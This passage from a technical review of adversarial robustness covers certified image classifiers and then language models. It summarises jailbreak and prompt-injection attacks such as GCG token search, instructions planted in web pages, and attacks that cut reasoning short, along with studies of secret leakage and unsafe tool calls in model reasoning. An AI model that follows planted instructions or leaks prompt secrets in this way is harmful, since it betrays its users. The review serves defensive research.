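The constraint adds no parameters to most designs, since it only limits the values that the weights can take. After training, the designer can compute $W$ once and discard $\theta$. Some designs need fewer parameters. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds each orthogonal matrix from a smaller one, which reduced a network with twelve such layers from 83 million parameters to 68 million.

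Computation can increase even when the parameter count stays the same. Lai and colleagues' convolutions need a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, and storing the finished matrices, one per frequency, takes far more memory than storing the parameters.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that computes it. Many programs estimate the largest singular value with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of twelve layers, the certified radius would be 85% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test by Tobler and colleagues in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

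### Certified accuracy with more data or compute

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks of fixed size on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure how much certified accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They kept compute constant by doubling the number of epochs when they halved the number of images. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about five points.

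The gain per doubling can't stay constant forever. The CIFAR-100 curve was almost flat for the smallest training sets, where accuracy was near chance, and the MNIST curve flattened at high accuracy. Extra compute helped much less than extra data. When Prach and Lampert trained for more epochs on the same images, certified accuracy rose at first and then levelled off.

They also trained on up to a million synthetic images, this time with more compute for larger sets. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank because the networks stayed the same size, and perhaps also because the generated images were of lower quality. Lai and colleagues' results suggest a similar slowdown. When they added 4 million synthetic images to the original 50,000, which is more than six doublings, certified accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.3%, or a little over one point per doubling.

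Prach and Lampert give a theoretical reason why robustness can take so much data. Suppose each input has many features equal to 1 or −1 and one tiny feature whose sign is the correct label. The large features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule with a separate answer for every combination. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature alone. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. The number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas in Schmidt and colleagues' example it grew only with the square root of the dimension.

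CIFAR-10 has useful features in directions where the images vary little. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached 85% test accuracy, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 9% certified accuracy.

### The best certified results

These are the certified accuracies of Lai and colleagues' BRONet and Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, at three Euclidean radii:

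| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 37 million | No | 81.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 40.7% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
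| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size added two points at the smallest radius but subtracted 2.6 at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting. Synthetic images helped far more than the added parameters. The 68-million-parameter BRONet trained with synthetic images beat the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without them by 5 points at the smallest radius and 11 at the largest. Outside data contributed indirectly, though, because according to Prach and Lampert, the group that made the synthetic images LipNeXt uses filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

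These percentages can't be compared with the best AutoAttack results, because the permitted changes are much smaller. The 81.7% for the largest LipNeXt applies to changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, while the 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 applies to changes of up to 8/255 in every value. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 36/255 alters each value by 0.65/255.

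On ImageNet, a BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with 2 million synthetic images, reached 40.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt, trained without synthetic images, reached 40.3% with a billion parameters and 41.2% with 2 billion. At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt reached 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. That radius is only about a sixth of the distance allowed by changing each pixel of a 224-by-224 image by up to 4/255.

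Size does help on larger datasets. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide, with roughly sixteen times the parameters, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Dividing a fixed number of parameters differently between depth and width mattered less. With a billion parameters, 32 blocks gave 30.0%, compared with 28.6% for 8 wider blocks and 28.9% for 128 narrower ones.

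### Whether Lipschitz networks underfit

A common objection to these networks is that they can't fit their training data. Hu and colleagues note that earlier ones often underfitted CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), Prach and Lampert wrote that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalising, and they proposed a more flexible activation function as a remedy.

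In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) reply that the constraint doesn't limit which images a classifier can get right. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. They trained one such network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

They blame the loss function instead. For two classes, the usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-\tau s})$, where $s$ is the score in favour of the correct class and $\tau$ is a scaling factor, normally 1. In an ordinary network $s$ can grow without limit, but in a constrained network it can't. With $\tau=1$, a correct answer with $s=0.2$ has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong answer with $s=-0.2$ has a loss of 0.80. The difference is so small that training may give up accuracy on difficult images to increase the margin on easy ones. With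 $\tau=20$, the losses are 0.02 and 4.02, so getting the answer right matters much more. With a well-chosen loss, a network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This answers the objection for clean accuracy but not for certified accuracy, because dividing the scores by the Lipschitz constant also divides the margins. Prach and Lampert built one architecture and trained it with two settings of the loss. One network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, while the other reached 61.7% certified accuracy but only 76.8% clean accuracy.

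Lai and colleagues argue that a low Lipschitz constant limits how many images can have large margins, and they prove a lower bound on the resulting loss. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the bound falls below zero, so it is too loose to confirm their argument. They also propose a loss that stops rewarding margins that are already large, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255 by 1.2 points.

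Another of Prach and Lampert's experiments provides the best evidence against underfitting. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on the test images. With 50,000 training images, the main problem is therefore generalisation rather than capacity, although they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

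### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for a network of any architecture without adding parameters. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two most common classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certified radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for certifying robustness to Euclidean changes. Smoothing needs much more computation than Lipschitz networks because it can only estimate the probabilities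 by sampling. Hu and colleagues put the number of network runs at thousands to tens of thousands per image, which is why most studies certify at most 1,000 test images. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, usually kept below 0.1%, and lowering that chance takes more runs.

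## Language models: size, adversarial training and reasoning time

A certified radius is useful for images because a small enough change to the pixels leaves the picture's content the same. Text has no equally small changes, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed by a tiny amount. Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small, since the prompt doesn't have to look natural.

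The attacker's goal is different too. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get a reply that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document so that the model abandons the user's task when it reads them. Researchers report the attack success rate (lower is better), usually counted only over inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack.

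Some attacks search for a string of tokens that works when added to the prompt. The standard one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to shortlist token swaps, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. In other attacks, a person or a second language model rewrites the whole request.

### Size without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned most of these models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unattacked emails correctly, which allowed a fair comparison between models of very different sizes.

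Increasing model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. Size made no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words. Results were just as uneven for Qwen2.5.

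The chat versions of Qwen2.5 were an exception, with larger models more consistently resisting GCG attacks meant to make them answer harmful questions. These models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe larger models learn more from it.

### Adversarial training compared with added size

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

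Adversarial training took very little compute. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOPs. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining one with a billion parameters took about $1.8\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. Adversarial training with 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute reduced GCG's success rate on spam from 50% to under 10% at one fixed attack budget. Doubling the model's size would take 100,000 times as much extra compute and might not help at all on spam.

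Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total compute to reach a given success rate, which agrees with the spam-classifier scaling law described earlier. Small and large models improved at about the same rate, so large models that started ahead kept their lead. As with image classifiers, better training improved the small model a great deal but didn't close the gap.

### The attacker's compute

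Attack success rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, Howe and colleagues fit

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and 2% of attacks succeed. An attacker with a hundred times the compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises the success rate to about 17%. A low success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how much compute the attacker used.

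The attacker had the advantage at every model size in the study. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the attack success rate at 2% by less than doubling the attack compute. Attacking larger models took more compute for a given amount of defence compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

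Part of this advantage comes from the compute needed to run a larger model, not from better defences, so better training can't give it to a small model. Every attack has to run the model, and a larger model takes more arithmetic per run. Before adversarial training, attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes after similar numbers of steps, so the larger models were harder to attack mostly because each step took more compute.

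### Adversarial training on internal activations

Searching for token attacks during training is slow, so some methods attack the model's internal vectors instead. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and each layer then computes new vectors, called activations. Both are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the activations of a middle layer. Neither method needs a larger deployed model.

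He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared these methods on classifiers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on film reviews:

| Training | Clean accuracy | GCG success rate | Trillion FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 97% | – |
| Token attacks | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
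| CAT | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| Low-rank version of LAT | 98% | 15% | 140 |

LAT made the model far more robust than training on token attacks did, and used about 1/22 of the compute per step. The difference was smaller for Pythia-1.4B, where GCG succeeded 14% of the time after LAT and 19% after training on token attacks. He and colleagues note that more rounds might have improved the token method. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with LAT was much harder to attack than an 8-billion-parameter model with no adversarial training.

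The low-rank version proposed by He and colleagues freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer. It also computes the training attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. The correction has to cover many tokens because later layers mix information between positions. On Pythia-1.4B, before pruning, GCG attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last twenty.

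For Llama, the low-rank version saved only 16% of the compute per step and raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 15%, which is a poor trade. It reduced peak memory much more, by 57% to 74% across the tests, so it is most useful when full LAT doesn't fit on the available hardware.

### Chat models and the loss of usefulness

Chat models need a different training objective because they have to go on answering ordinary requests. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the CAT objective as

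$$\min_\theta\Big\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is its list of embeddings, $y$ is a harmful reply and $\tilde y$ is a safe one. The attack $\delta^*$ moves each embedding by at most 0.05 to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. The first term trains the model to prefer the safe reply despite the attack. The second trains it to give a good answer $v$ to an ordinary request $u$.

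Fu and Wang trained six chat models this way. They measured each model's usefulness by how often a larger language model chose its answers over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
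| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Each training run took less than 17 minutes, and GCG became less successful against every model. Gemma-2B, the smallest, was then slightly harder to attack than two of the 7-billion-parameter models. But usefulness fell sharply. Mistral's win rate dropped by 75 points, and much of its apparent robustness may therefore come from being a worse assistant.

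Nobody knows exactly why training a model against attacks on embeddings helps it resist attacks on tokens. Fu and Wang prove that, for a simplified transformer trained on linear regression, larger attacks on the embeddings during training lower an upper bound on the error when someone alters the inputs themselves. The bound includes a constant that doesn't shrink, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size.

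The same bound motivated a penalty to keep the singular values of the embedding matrix close together. The penalty raised Vicuna's win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, but also raised GCG's success rate from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%, so it isn't a dependable fix.

### Longer reasoning in place of parameters

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, and it can write more without adding parameters. Generating one token takes about $2N$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the parameter count. A model with 10 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as one with 100 billion that writes 200.

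Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, with no adversarial training for the tasks they tested. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as reasoning got longer. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model that barely reasons can't work out what the attacker wants. In most settings, longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of attacks that planted instructions in web pages to zero.

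Human attackers also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned longer, but they still succeeded. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level, when reused at another, succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but the rate barely fell across the top three levels.

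Longer reasoning helped less, or not at all, in several cases:

- Some requests were ambiguous. When another language model could rephrase a harmful request freely, it kept succeeding within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful intent from the wording, and Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the resulting replies no longer broke the model's rules.
- Attackers who could set the input vectors directly, which ordinary users can't do, still succeeded often. Reasoning helped when the vectors were limited to a normal length, but enough of them still worked well.
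- Some attacks made the model reason less. This worked much better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview.
- The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive reasoning. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones.

The study doesn't give the models' parameter counts, so it can't say how much extra reasoning would replace a given number of parameters.

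### Smaller open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set length or prompting the model to continue until it reached that length. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. It resisted about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt with the smaller budget and about 80% with the larger. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any model, which fits the results for ambiguous requests on o1.

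These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted anything unsafe in the reasoning, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to under 20% with 16,000.

Their explanation is based on probability. If each token has a probability of at least $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p=0.0001$, this lower bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

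The reversal matters more for some attacks than for others. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer is. But mentioning a planted instruction in the reasoning and then ignoring it is usually harmless, and Wu and colleagues say the drop for prompt injection is less of a practical concern.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk, because some models can use tools while they reason. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in about 87% with a budget of 8,000. The model had no real tools, so this is only early evidence.

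### The RICH hypothesis

Extra reasoning helped little with attacked images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of one set of attacked images, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning tested. The paper proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation at inference helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If the attack has already corrupted the model's internal representation of an object, longer reasoning won't restore it.

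Researchers asked models to classify 200 attacked images, both directly and after describing what they saw. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder had light adversarial training, while Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training throughout, building on the web-scale CLIP training described earlier.

| Model | Adversarial training | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 |
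| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 |

The 72- and 90-billion-parameter models gained less than the much smaller, adversarially trained LLaVA models, so size can't explain the benefit. The accuracies aren't comparable across the table, because the two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30. McDonald and colleagues say that only the adversarially trained models improved significantly, but this depends on their strict threshold of 0.01, since the gains for LLaVA and Qwen had p-values of 0.042 and 0.013.

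Attacks tailored to each model gave a clearer difference. McDonald and colleagues told the model to trust the prompt's text over the image, and added computation by repeating a correct description of the pictured object there. With pixel changes of up to 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA.

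The best test of the hypothesis at a fixed size used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it little more robust at first, but helped significantly after its image encoder was adversarially trained, which added no parameters. However, some versions of the encoder were more robust from the start and gained little from longer reasoning, possibly because training had already provided most of the benefit. The relationship between robustness and the gain from longer reasoning may therefore level off or reverse once a model is robust enough.

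### Comparison with image classifiers

Training on a weak attack is a poor defence for language models, as it was for the image networks that had no robustness to PGD after training on one-step attacks. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on random strings of tokens, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models and fell less for large ones. Training on GCG, by contrast, also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients.

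Someone attacking a language model can also choose where to put the text, a problem that a fixed limit on pixel changes mostly hides. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the attack elsewhere. When it came 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no size of model was reliably robust. Extra parameters can therefore help a model cope with attacks it hasn't trained on, and a test that uses only the training attack would miss this.

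Longer attacks may be easier to defend against than attacks in new positions. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues in which training on short added strings protected models against quadratically longer ones. A small model may therefore benefit more from training on attacks in many positions than from training on longer attacks, though none of these studies tested that directly.

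## Testing reported gains: stronger attacks, clean accuracy and invalid images

Image classifiers, like language models, can look more robust than they are when the test attack is too weak or too familiar. Suppose a large network keeps 54% accuracy under attack and a small one keeps 50%, and a new training method raises the small one to 54% without adding parameters. This result alone doesn't show that the method closed the gap. The attack may have missed image changes that still fool the small network, or the network may have lost accuracy on clean images or become weaker against other kinds of change. The large network might also gain just as much from the new method. The gap between sizes is usually only a few points, so a modest error in any of these comparisons can account for all of it.

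### Re-tests of published defences

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published defences that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points for 13 defences and by more than 30 for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from running PGD with 180 restarts. All nine results for defences with random components fell too.

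Among the 25 CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255, the median fall from reported robust accuracy was 4.0 points. This is more than WRN-70-16's usual lead over WRN-28-10, so an ordinary evaluation error could hide the whole difference. Some defences fell much further, including one that dropped from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training.

One of the 49 changed the activation function to k-winners-take-all, which keeps the largest outputs of a layer, sets the rest to zero and adds no parameters. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a slightly larger change. The designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's FAB attack found no adversarial examples, but the gradient-free Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.4%, and the full AutoAttack cut it to 18.5%.

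Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also defeated this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They explain that such methods can end up worse than plain adversarial training if they weaken the attack used in training, because the network then never learns to resist strong attacks.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed architecture

A more recent case keeps the architecture the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network guesses a class, partly at random, and training makes that guess more likely only if it is correct. Neither network in the table had adversarial training.

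| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack's first attack (improved PGD) | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images made for the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The 51-point gain under PGD almost disappears under every other attack. Zou and colleagues traced the gain to the network's gradients. On the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network with the gain, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Its gradients were also about six times smaller.

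The last row of the table is the clearest evidence. An attacker who knows the network's weights could always use images made for a different network, so a thorough direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one. Here the transferred images did far more damage, so PGD had missed adversarial examples.

The 56% accuracy under PGD should also have raised suspicion on its own, because the attack could change an image by a Euclidean distance of 7.0. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows at most 1.74, and the top network on RobustBench's Euclidean CIFAR-10 track keeps 87.3% accuracy at a distance of only 0.5.

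Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training scored 36.3% under AutoAttack's first attack, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone, and kept most of its lead on transferred images. But Zou and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning for 2,000 epochs and with the ordinary loss for only 100. The comparison holds parameter count fixed but not training compute, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

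### How much AutoAttack overstates robustness

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) examined how loose AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy is. They built new combinations of attacks that search for the smallest harmful change to each image. They chose the combinations using 17 robust networks, then tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

With the usual limit on how much each pixel value can change, the new attacks found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. On the 13 test networks, their estimates of robust accuracy were 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's on average. Across all 30 networks, they lowered the estimate by at most 0.5 points. With a limit on the Euclidean size of the change instead, they lowered the estimates by 1.5 points on average, with average drops of about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet. The estimate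 for one ImageNet network fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

For standard adversarially trained networks under the usual threat model, AutoAttack's error is probably small compared with the gap between network sizes. This conclusion doesn't extend to methods that interfere with gradients, such as MeanSparse, which has a zero-gradient region. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which they say can't test such defences faithfully.

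Standard adversarial training may sometimes mask gradients too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing toolkit, cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES masks gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$. It also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that was stronger than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defences. Many of the small-network results above use TRADES, so they are worth checking with a gradient-free or transferred attack.

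Robustness rankings also depend on how much an attack may change each pixel value. When Scionis and colleagues varied this limit on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking. A small network that matches a large one at 4/255 may not match it at 2/255 or 8/255.

### Clean accuracy lost to robust training

A method can also raise robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, as TRADES does when $\beta$ increases. *VanillaBench* measures this cost for 186 robust networks on RobustBench by comparing each one's clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network. Where no published figure existed for the same architecture, it used a related one, so the exact matches are more reliable. These are the average losses in percentage points:

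| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

The 17.5-point loss of clean accuracy for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. *VanillaBench* lists one WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. It uses exactly the same figure for the same substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 baseline seems to have been used for CIFAR-100 by mistake. The 14.0-point loss from exact architecture matches is more reliable, though it is based on only ten networks.

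Newer training methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98. Some of these networks were trained on extra data that ordinary networks didn't have, so the comparison may understate that loss.

*VanillaBench* doesn't group its results by network size, but in the earlier experiments, TRADES and CutMix both reduced clean accuracy more in small ResNets than in WideResNets, which suggests that small networks lose more. The difference may fade with enough data, at least among fairly large networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 has 93.11% clean accuracy, only 0.6 points less than their WRN-94-16, which has more than four times as many parameters.

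### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

Robust accuracy is a valid measure only if attacked images still show what their labels say. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their WRN-94-16. Three people and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then classified the originals, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images.

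An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the correct label, or if one judge chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into something else. The rest showed no clear object.

The judges were not tested on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. If they got all of those right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, which is therefore an estimate of the most a person could score on these images. All three judges were members of the research team, and three people are too few to establish that maximum. However, the estimate agrees with the plateau near 90% in the team's scaling formula, which comes from separate data.

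Removing the 727 invalid images raises the WRN-94-16's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Whether this widens or narrows the gap between large and small networks depends on how many of the small network's errors are also on invalid images. Before removal, the WRN-82-8 scores 71.59%, 2.1 points below the WRN-94-16. If it failed on the same 727 images, its corrected score would be 77.2% (7,159 out of 9,273), and the gap would grow slightly to 2.3 points.

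But AutoAttack makes different images for each network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones did. Attacks on a less robust network may therefore leave more images recognisable, so fewer of its errors would be on invalid images. If only 500 of the WRN-82-8's errors were on invalid images, its corrected score would be 75.4% and the gap would be 4.1 points. The standard benchmark may understate the gap between small and large networks, but testing this would require people to judge the images that fool a small network.

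The ceiling will matter more as scores rise. Once large networks approach 90%, they will have little room to improve, so the gap between large and small networks will shrink even if small networks improve no faster than before.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

The networks that Scionis and colleagues tested include two ResNet-18s from the same earlier study by Rade. One had adversarial training with a limit on each pixel value, and the other with a limit on Euclidean distance. These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies under the strongest of the new attack combinations:

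| Limit in the test | Trained with a limit per pixel value | Trained with a Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| Euclidean distance 0.5 | 65.3% | 77.1% |
| Changes adding up to 12 | 4.4% | 43.6% |

The last limit allows an attacker to switch about a dozen pixel values from fully dark to fully bright. The network that scores better on the usual benchmark has almost no robustness to such changes, and the other network is ten times as accurate against them.

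A network can score well on the usual benchmark and still be weak against other kinds of change. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first across the whole range of limits per pixel value scored 66.7% at 8/255, but only 62.7% at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and 7.8% when the changes could add up to 12. The Euclidean-trained ResNet-18 beat it by 14 and 36 points on those last two tests. A method that raises a small network's score at 8/255 may therefore have improved its resistance to only one kind of change.

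### Two published claims compared

Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 scores 0.9 points higher than the older WRN-70-16. Gonçalves and colleagues report that their activation module adds 5.0 points to a ResNet-18. These gains aren't directly comparable because the two comparisons hold different things fixed.

| | WRN-82-8 against WRN-70-16 | ResNet-18 with and without the module |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 79 million against 267 million | The module adds 2.4% |
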